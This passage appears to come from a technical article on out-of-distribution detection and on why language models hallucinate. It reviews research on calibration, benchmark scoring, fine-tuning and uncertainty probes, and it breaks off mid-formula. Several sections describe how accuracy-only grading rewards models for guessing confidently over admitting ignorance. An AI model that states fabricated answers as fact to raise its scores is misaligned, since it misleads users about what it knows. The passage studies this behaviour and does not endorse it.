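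In a ReLU network without added constants, the two effects multiply. Scaling the input by α scales every logit by α, while a direction the weights hardly use makes the logits small to begin with. In the two-weight network, the logit at (0, 1) is a fiftieth of the logit at (1, 0). Making the input 50 times as long, at (0, 50), raises the logit to 5 and the confidence back to 99.3%, which cancels the effect of the unfamiliar direction.

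Filtering can matter more than scaling for images because pixel values are bounded, but scaling could easily matter more for sensor data. Pearce and colleagues also question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD.

Architecture also affects how networks extrapolate. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyses infinitely wide networks with ReLU-like units. Without normalisation, there is always some training set that leads to extremely large predictions far from the training data, but a single layer normalisation prevents this.

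*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also separates the two behaviours, with a network either extending its last affine piece or falling back on an average. It claims that in high dimensions a network falls back on the average when an input is distant enough, but this can't be true of every distant input, since scaling up an input has the opposite effect in a plain ReLU network. The paper adds that the average can be the more dangerous answer, because a plausible middle value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. That seems right for a network that predicts ages and answers 35 for every strange photograph. But when a classifier gives each digit 10%, anyone who looks at the probabilities gets a clear warning.

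### Which cause accounts for the remaining errors

Softmax confidence still misses many OOD inputs, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. They distinguished the following causes.

- Saturation: the highest probability rounds to exactly 1 for both familiar and OOD inputs, so confidence can't rank them.
- Extrapolation: an OOD input lands in a part of feature space that no familiar input occupies, but where softmax confidence is high.
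- Ambiguity: some familiar inputs rightly get low confidence because their classes overlap, which makes them hard to tell from OOD inputs.
- Feature overlap: familiar and OOD inputs land at the same place in feature space.

They trained a ResNet18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD data. Their baseline score was the evenness of the softmax probabilities. To measure saturation, they divided the logits by ten before applying softmax and recorded how much the AUROC improved. They then replaced softmax with a density model, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the familiar inputs' feature vectors. This model can flag an input in an empty part of feature space even if softmax is confident there, so they attributed its further improvement to extrapolation and ambiguity together. They attributed the remaining gap between the density model's AUROC and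 100% to feature overlap.

| Training data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
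| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Saturation caused no loss in these networks, although a caption in the paper calls it the dominant cause. The paper also gives the overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7 points, but the AUROC of 89.3% and the average of 7.4 both imply that it should be 10.7.

On average, feature overlap contributed more to failure than extrapolation and ambiguity combined. But for the digit and clothing networks, extrapolation and ambiguity together contributed about six times as much as overlap. Overlap contributed more for the three networks trained on colour photographs, and CIFAR-100 accounts for almost half of the total. The usual explanation, extrapolation, therefore fits a digit classifier that receives a photo of a shoe better than it fits a classifier of varied photographs.

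Even simple images can share features with a class the network was trained on. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, it consistently mapped MNIST digits to the same features as boots and labelled them boots with high confidence.

The experiment can't separate extrapolation from ambiguity, but another result suggests that ambiguity can matter a lot. In a study the paper cites, researchers added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST. Softmax confidence then separated the digits from clothing with an AUROC of 84.0%, compared with the roughly 94% that Pearce and colleagues got with ordinary MNIST. A method that combined the features with a density model reached 99.8% on the ambiguous version, so the features still contained nearly all the information needed to separate digits from clothing.

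If the density model describes the familiar features badly, it misses inputs that a better model could detect, and the method wrongly counts those misses as overlap. The researchers also tuned the model to get the highest AUROC, which would make overlap look smaller. The choice of score can matter a lot too. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests, a distance score did far worse than softmax confidence at detecting new objects, so the same subtraction would have given extrapolation a negative contribution. The split between 4.2 and 7.4 points is therefore a rough estimate for one architecture and five datasets.

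Pre-training on a large dataset may remove much of the overlap, because it gives the network features that the final task doesn't need. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet on satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves. The softmax score had an average AUROC of 99.5% and the density model reached 100.0%, so overlap can't explain the softmax score's remaining errors. But they used a different architecture, and satellite images and bean leaves may be easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper also cites a more direct comparison, which kept CIFAR-10 as the training data. In that comparison, pre-training raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.8% to 95.7% on house numbers, and from 77.6% to 83.8% on a wider range of OOD images.

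## What language-model training rewards when there is no known answer

Unlike an image classifier that hasn't been given a way to abstain, a language model can decline to answer, because its vocabulary contains the tokens needed to write "I don't know". Softmax still forces a choice of some token at every step, but the finished sequence can be an abstention. The output layer alone therefore can't explain why a language model makes up a date of birth.

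### How a spread of dates becomes one date

Suppose a prompt asks for the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data. For the first token, the model gives 10% to "I", which would begin "I don't know", and 7.5% to each of the twelve months. After a month, it divides the probability evenly among the days. Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%, which fairly reflects how little information the training data contain about the birthday. But if the system samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it writes a specific date 90% of the time. If it samples "March", the finished text doesn't show that March had a probability of only 7.5%.

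The output also depends on the rule for picking tokens. A system that always takes the most probable token would write "I don't know" here, because "I" has 10% and each month has only 7.5%. If "I" had 5% instead, each month would have 7.9% and the same rule would produce a date.

Averaging the token probabilities can hide the problem. In a ten-token sentence about the birthday, eight tokens might be predictable wording with a probability of 99% each. If the month has a probability of 7.5% and the day 3.2%, the average is still about 80%.

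In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 7 March (or 3 July), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The different answers are consistent with the model spreading probability over many dates, though three samples are too few to establish that.

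### Why fitting text produces errors

Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, wanted to explain why a model would assign probability to false dates even if its training text contained no mistakes. Their proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and let p̂ be the model's distribution. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. For the judging task, half of the test statements come from p and half are errors picked at random. The model can act as a judge if we call a statement valid whenever p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this judge gets wrong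 ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If an erroneous statement is above the threshold, it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. If a valid statement is below the threshold, it makes up p(x)/2 of the test, so doubling the combined share of these statements gives the share of training text below the threshold. A calibrated model assigns the same total probability below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|,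 and the rest goes to errors.

We can check this with 1,000 people who are mentioned equally often. Each has 365 possible birthdays, so there are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. We also count "I don't know" as valid, though the text never contains it. Suppose a model has learned 800 of the birthdays and the other 200 were missing from its training data.

| What the model does about the 200 missing birthdays | 2 err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
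|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all 365 dates | 20% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Writes "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | Below zero | 0% |
| Never mentions these people | 20% | 20% | Below zero | 0% |
| Gives the correct dates by luck | 0% | 0% | Below zero | 0% |

In the first row, each date for a missing person has a probability of 0.001/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects all 200 true statements. The second and third models never make an error, but they are miscalibrated as a result. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply the bound to similar error-free models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. Their model that repeats its training data is perfectly calibrated because they assume that the data include every valid statement.

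Training tends to remove the miscalibration. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a common factor and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the loss initially changes at a rate of magnitude δ as the factor moves away from one. So unless δ is zero, some factor lowers the loss.

Training also penalizes a model for abstaining on facts it hasn't seen before. The first time a person's birthday appears in the training text, it is new to the model, but the text gives a date. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates has a loss 4.6 higher at that point than a model that spreads all of its probability over the dates. Adding honest abstentions to the training text would reduce this penalty, but a calibrated model would still give dates as often as the text does.

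### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the birthdays missing from a training set by looking at it, but Alan Turing's missing-mass estimate approximates how often they will come up. It is based on the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If many facts in a sample appear only once, further sampling will probably turn up many new ones. The model may have memorised the facts it saw once, but the errors come from facts it never saw.

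Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr, and apply it to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. With N training examples and at least m wrong answers to each question, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In their simplified version of the result, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model should err on at least 20% of birthdays after pre-training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The full formula includes correction terms that can greatly lower this minimum. For a calibrated model, it gives 18.0% with 100 million examples, 7.7% with one million, and no useful minimum with 10,000. They also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% with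 100 million examples. With enough data, the share of facts that appear only once, called the singleton rate, is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

### What the proof does not assume

The proof treats a model only as a probability distribution over statements. It doesn't rely on softmax, transformers or next-word prediction, so the same bound would apply to a network with a different output layer if it fitted the text equally well. In the proof, questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, so the bound doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs. A question about an obscure person's birthday has a familiar form and a correct answer, unlike the shoe given to a digit classifier. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate source of error.

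Their account therefore competes with the architectural explanations of invented birthdays, but not of every mistake, because it includes architectural limits under "poor models". For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after both. If both sentences are equally common, the model errs at least half the time when completing them. This is another case of feature overlap, this time between two defined inputs instead of a defined and an undefined one.

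Kalai and colleagues restrict their claim to base models, the models that pre-training produces. They agree with critics that hallucination isn't inevitable for every system, since one could look up answers in a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know". The restriction matters for chatbots, which go through further training that can make them less calibrated. In published measurements on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. When δ, the bound's measure of miscalibration, is large, the bound is uninformative, so it can't explain why a finished chatbot still makes up dates.

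Others might object to the definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors directly.

The result for facts seen once also applies only to facts without a pattern. Models often invent book and article references, even though publications tend to be mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models cause these errors, so the singleton rate doesn't predict all hallucinations. For facts without a pattern, they report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely agreed with the predicted relationship.

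### Imitating people who know the answer

A simpler explanation is that models imitate text by people who knew what they were writing about. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) uses the example of legal briefs, in which lawyers cite real cases and would never write that they don't know the case law. When a model can't reproduce the right citation, an invented one in the right format is closer to a real brief than an admission of ignorance, so training on text prediction reinforces it more strongly. According to the page, this doesn't require the model to have an inner motive to imitate.

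This fits well with Kalai and colleagues' proof, which gives each question its own probability that the training text answers it at all. In legal briefs, that probability is close to one. The imitation account suggests that models should abstain less in kinds of writing where people rarely do. Researchers could test this by comparing briefs with online discussions, for example.

*If Anyone Builds It* also claims that the behaviour persists when a prompt tells the model to admit ignorance, because the model is imitating a lawyer who knows the precedents. DeepSeek-V3 did behave this way on the birthday question, but the claim is too strong for chatbots in general, because instructions can greatly change how often they abstain.

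### Graders that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive the later stages of training to a different cause, the way language models are tested. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a probability q of being right scores q points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever q is above zero. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would score about 2.7 points and produce about 997 false dates.

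A penalty for errors changes this. For the CIFAR-10 system that could abstain, a penalty of 4 points made guessing worthwhile only above 80% confidence. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points sets that threshold at t. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing the 1,000 birthdays would score about −995.

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

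The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
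| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt explains the scoring, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. That explanation cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, so its low error rate had come mostly from declining to answer rather than from knowing more. The drop is also strong evidence that abstention in these models depends on training and instructions, and that the output layer doesn't prevent it.

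It is less certain how much test scores affect model behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, algorithms and models, which would favour guessing even if nobody intended it, though OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which abstains often, despite the incentive to guess. Search tools leave fewer answers unknown, but the incentive remains whenever a search fails.

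Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* extends the exam comparison to pre-training. It argues that guessing is the rational strategy because correct guesses are rewarded and wrong ones go unpunished, and that models carry this strategy into ordinary use. This describes grading by accuracy well, but not cross-entropy loss. A model minimizes expected loss by matching the true frequencies, but maximizes expected accuracy by always giving the most likely answer. If 1% of people in some position were called John Smith, a model that minimized loss would produce that name 1% of the time, while one that maximized accuracy might produce it every time. Sampling from probabilities that match the true frequencies can therefore look like guessing even when training doesn't reward guesses. The post also argues that the model registers how unlikely its guess is, a claim that requires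 evidence about the model's internal activations.

### How often models abstained in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four larger models. They published accuracy and a score that subtracts errors, from which we can calculate the other shares in this table. They then tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't.

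| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate because it answered the most questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 came close by abstaining on a third of the questions. The consistency check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. The comparison used default settings and was not controlled, and its figures may not hold for later models.

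The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also penalizes wrong answers, using a net score that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

SimpleQA questions all have answers, but *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented names of microbial species. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The models described a nonexistent species as if it were real in 33.6% of responses, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names.

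GPT-5 did far better on fictional microbes than on obscure facts, perhaps because the microbe prompt included an option to decline and the plain SimpleQA prompt did not. An invented name may also be easier to recognise than a gap in what a model has learned about a real person. But GPT-5 was among the models that described images nobody had supplied, so a low error rate on one kind of undefined input doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

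### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. In earlier experiments, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed the training directly (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*). They worked with fine-tuning, a stage after pre-training in which a model trains on example questions and answers. They called a question unfamiliar if the pre-trained model did badly on it when given a few examples of the task.

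During fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss on familiar questions by using what it learned earlier. On unfamiliar questions, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", which is the optimal constant solution (OCS) calculated from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone. They predicted that the model would default to this guess when later asked unfamiliar questions.

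Researchers trained two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In the first model's dataset, the correct letters were evenly distributed. In the second's, the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as answers. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. Since only the unfamiliar examples differed between the datasets, this is good evidence that those examples determine how a model answers unfamiliar questions.

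Open-ended trivia questions gave a similar result. A model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that response instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. For a model to abstain more often on unfamiliar questions, the "I don't know" answers had to be attached to training questions it couldn't answer.

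The same paper provides the controlled test that the grading argument lacks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version abstaining also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. A random guess among four letters earns

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. This proves that scoring can produce either behaviour in one fairly small model from 2023. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from scoring.

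### When new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't learned might teach it to assert things without a basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, and labelled the fact unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data.

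The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Early in training they did little harm, because it had not yet fitted most of them. As it did, accuracy on test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the shares of the dataset that are known facts and unknown facts the model has fitted. With a half-and-half dataset, fitting only the known facts gives a predicted accuracy of 40.6%, and fitting the unknown ones as well lowers it to 36.4%. In the extreme case, a model that trained only on unknown facts until it had fitted them all could answer just 55.8% of the questions it had originally answered reliably. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

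Later work confirms the effect and investigates its cause. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found it in long answers and in individual claims within instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the effect as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts, which it had reliably reproduced before fine-tuning, rose to 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, limited the drop to about two points,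 and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues changed the names in the new facts. Facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused increasing forgetting, while up to a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost none. For example, after training on a statement that the fictional city "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. If fine-tuning simply taught the model to answer regardless of what it had learned, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored ones that have similar internal representations. This resembles the false readings between overlapping features in superposition.

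This is evidence against learned guessing as the main cause of these errors, but it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that the model could previously answer, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions that it never could. Self-distillation protects the answers a model already knows. For questions it never could answer, the model still needs training examples or rewards that make "I don't know" the better output.

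## Whether language models register that they do not know

A language model could invent a date of birth for either of two reasons. The network might map an unknown name to the same place in feature space as a known one, as a clothing classifier did with digits and ankle boots, so that nothing inside it marks the name as unknown. Or it might mark the name as unknown in a form that hardly affects what it writes. In the second case the signal only needs to be connected to the output, but in the first, training would have to create it.

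In the two-weight network, x₂ is a largely unused signal that an input is unfamiliar. It is 0 at the training point (1, 0) and 5 at the unfamiliar point (0.9, 5), but the network gives A a probability of 99.3% at both. Suppose we add a third output, "I don't know", with the logit 3x₂. At (0.9, 5) that logit is 15 and the logit of A is 5, so "I don't know" gets nearly all the probability. At (1, 0) the logit of "I don't know" is 0, and A keeps 98.7%.

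Researchers look for unused signals with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations differ between, for example, answerable and unanswerable questions, but not that the network uses the difference or that the difference reflects what the network knows. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

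### How far uncertain questions spread out

In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave open language models three sets of questions. The factual set has 500 easy questions, such as what the capital of Greece is, which the models answer with over 85% accuracy. The impossible set has 2,000 questions that either assume something false, such as that George Washington had a TikTok username, or lack necessary context, as in "Is the server online?" The third set, from the benchmarks TruthfulQA and PopQA, has answerable questions, but the models get only 20% to 30% of these right.

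For each question, the researchers recorded the hidden state, which is the vector of activations at the last token. They then estimated how many dimensions the states spread over locally, using the distances r₁ to r_k from one state to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / (average of log(r_i / r_k)).

LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. If points lie along a line, about half of a point's neighbours within a given distance are less than half that distance away. In ten dimensions, about half are more than 93% of that distance away, because most of a ten-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. Neighbours at nearly equal distances therefore indicate many dimensions.

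| Model | Factual | Low-accuracy questions | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.4 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, uncertain inputs have two to three times the intrinsic dimensionality of factual ones, but in the paper's results for seven language models, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.6. An image generator, PixArt-Σ, reached 2.5, with 12.5 dimensions for paradoxical prompts and 5.0 for ordinary ones. A second measure, the effective number of directions over a whole set of questions, roughly doubled in the language models. Some of that doubling could come from the different sizes of the sets, because the measure can't exceed the number of questions. If the researchers used every question, the limit was 500 for the factual set and 2,000 for the impossible set.

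The wording of the questions could also explain part of the difference. The published examples from the factual set repeat a few patterns, such as "What is the capital of…" and "Who wrote…", while the impossible questions vary more in form and subject. Similar sentences should produce similar hidden states whether or not the model can answer them.

Ruscio and Thompson also measured how far each group lies along the direction from the average factual state to the average uncertain one. In the last layer of Qwen 2.5, the averages were −22.5 for factual questions, 93.9 for low-accuracy ones and 125.0 for impossible ones. They conclude that the model detects uncertainty correctly, but some separation is guaranteed because they calculated the direction from the same groups.

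### Invented identifiers with known codes

It is hard to be sure whether a model learned the answer to an ordinary question in training. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a random five-digit code for each of 1,600 identifiers, E000000 to E001599. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The model declined to give codes for identifiers outside the training set when run without the adapter, but with it gave a specific code for them, often with high confidence.

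For each trained identifier, the researchers averaged the hidden states from several phrasings of the question to get a reference point. They then tested two scores, both measured just before the first digit of the answer. The first is the distance from a new question's hidden state to the nearest reference point. The second is the entropy of the output probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, which for ten digits is 0 if one digit has all the probability and 3.3 if all ten are equally likely.

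| Question | Correct answers | Average distance | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained identifier | 100% | 22 | 0.00 |
| Trained identifier, new phrasing | 100% | 35 | 0.00 |
| Trained identifier, with a different code in the prompt | 32% | 102 | 0.11 |
| Identifier outside the training set | 0% | 133 | 0.38 |

Over all 450 test questions, distance separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, against 96.8% for entropy. But about 13% of the invented codes had an entropy near zero, so an entropy threshold strict enough to catch all the invented codes would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers. A distance threshold could catch every invented code without rejecting any correct answer.

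In this experiment, then, unknown identifiers did not merge with known ones. The invented codes are further evidence of this. They matched some trained identifier's code 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict, but only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the identifier nearest in feature space. That share should have been much higher if the model had simply confused each unknown identifier with its nearest neighbour.

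Whether unknown inputs stay separate from known ones depends on training. The main result comes from an adapter in the network's feedforward layers, trained on 53 phrasings of the question. When Liang and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on one phrasing, distance separated known from unknown identifiers well for 50 identifiers, with an AUROC of 98.8%, but no better than chance for 400 or more, and the AUROC was 43.4% for all 1,600. This comparison changes the training itself, so it is stronger evidence about cause than a probe. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the varied training also included 1,000 examples of refusing to answer about unknown identifiers. If it did, those examples may have helped keep the unknown identifiers separate.

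The researchers then tested the unmodified model on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. Distance reached an AUROC of 100%, compared with 62.2% for entropy. The perfect score is much less impressive than it looks, because they built the reference points from three phrasings of each question the model had answered correctly. If the tested phrasing is one of the three, a correctly answered question helps to determine its own reference point.

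This alone can produce perfect separation. Suppose every hidden state is a random vector of length 1 in many dimensions, so that any two are nearly perpendicular. The distance from a state h to an average that includes it is

|h − (h + a + b)/3| = √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.82.

A state that isn't included in the average is at a distance of √(1 + 3/9), or about 1.15. Correct answers would be closer every time, even though these hidden states contain no information about knowledge. The invented identifiers provide better evidence, because trained identifiers stayed close to their reference points under phrasings not used in training.

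A fairer test used reference points from capitals only and applied them to the other two subjects. The AUROC was 84.9% for languages and continents combined, but 17.1% for languages alone and 52.8% for continents alone, so the combined figure must come mainly from a difference between the two kinds of question. On TruthfulQA, the same reference points gave 47.6%, about chance. Distance from known facts seems to work only where someone has already collected similar known facts.

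### Concepts in noise and shuffled text

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied inputs with little or no structure. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary is meant to separate features stored in superposition. They call the resulting features "concepts".

Their most extreme test used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They gave it 1.3 million images of random noise and trained an autoencoder on each layer's activations. To interpret the concepts the autoencoders learned, they found which of 50,000 ImageNet photographs activated each concept most. For many concepts, these photographs had closely related labels, even though the autoencoders had been trained only on activations from noise.

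The researchers also added each concept's direction to the hidden states of 32 unrelated photographs. Some concepts, mainly from early and middle layers, changed CLIP's label to the concept's own on all 32. This shows that directions found in noise can control the network's output. It doesn't show that CLIP would confidently call the noise a dog, because the concepts' meanings come from photographs and they made the concepts unnaturally strong.

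The text experiments used shuffled words instead of pure noise. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, text with every word shuffled activated up to 81 more concepts on average than ordinary text. The increase was largest in a middle layer, and it was smaller when longer passages were shuffled as units. Shuffled photographs also activated more concepts in CLIP, up to 38 more.

This appears to conflict with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that new objects activate fewer features. But they counted features in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, while the increase here peaked in the middle of a transformer. The autoencoders may also contribute to the increase, because they were trained on ordinary inputs and may need more directions to approximate an unusual hidden state even if the network isn't using more concepts.

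Scrambled input produces different activity inside the model from ordinary input, but the difference may reflect odd word order rather than a lack of knowledge. To connect concepts with errors, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for unsupported content. The concepts active while Gemma processed the article explained about 27% of the variation in the scores. They also predicted whether a score would be above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

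This correlation could arise because some articles are harder to summarise, so the researchers also switched off the ten most predictive of the 16,384 concepts. The average score of the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72, which suggests that the concepts probably contribute to the errors. But the researchers chose these summaries for their high scores, and almost any disturbance would lower some of them, so the drop may overstate the concepts' effect.

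### Whether the output uses the signal

Ruscio and Thompson argue that models detect uncertainty but store it in a direction to which the output layer barely responds. To measure the output's sensitivity, they moved hidden states a tiny distance ε along the direction from factual to uncertain questions and divided the resulting change in the output probabilities by ε². In the last layer of Llama 3.2, the average hidden states for the two groups of questions were 21.5 apart, yet the sensitivity was only about 0.005. They also found that the change in the hidden state that would most increase the logits of words such as "unsure" and "unknown" was nearly perpendicular to the uncertainty direction.

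A control in the same study weakens this evidence. In the middle layers of the 3B Llama model, sensitivity was 10.8 along the uncertainty direction and 10.6 along a random one, so the output doesn't seem especially insensitive to uncertainty. Near-perpendicularity is also normal in thousands of dimensions, where most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one.

Larger steps along the uncertainty direction did affect the output more than random ones. In the late layers of the Llama model, they changed the most probable token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for random steps. In Qwen 2.5, the figures were 16% and 15%. In the paper's summary figures for Llama 3.2 3B, sensitivity is five to nine times higher after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, although the paper claims that this tuning suppresses sensitivity.

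The researchers explain the weak connection by the gradient of cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing towards the correct token however probable it already is. They conclude that the loss has no minimum at an uncertain output and that training therefore gives the network no abstention state to settle into. They also report that hidden states for uncertain questions form more than 100 clusters in the later layers of Llama 3.2, whereas a single "I don't know" state would form one. Those clusters could instead reflect the questions' different subjects.

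A model that can't predict a birthday minimises its expected loss by spreading probability over the dates, so the loss can have a minimum at which the model is uncertain. An abstention such as "I don't know" is also a definite sequence of tokens, so if the training data included abstentions, the push towards definite tokens would make the model more likely to produce them.

The paper's most striking experiment connects detection to the output directly. The researchers trained a linear probe on a middle layer to tell factual questions from uncertain ones, and then added

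γ × P(uncertain)

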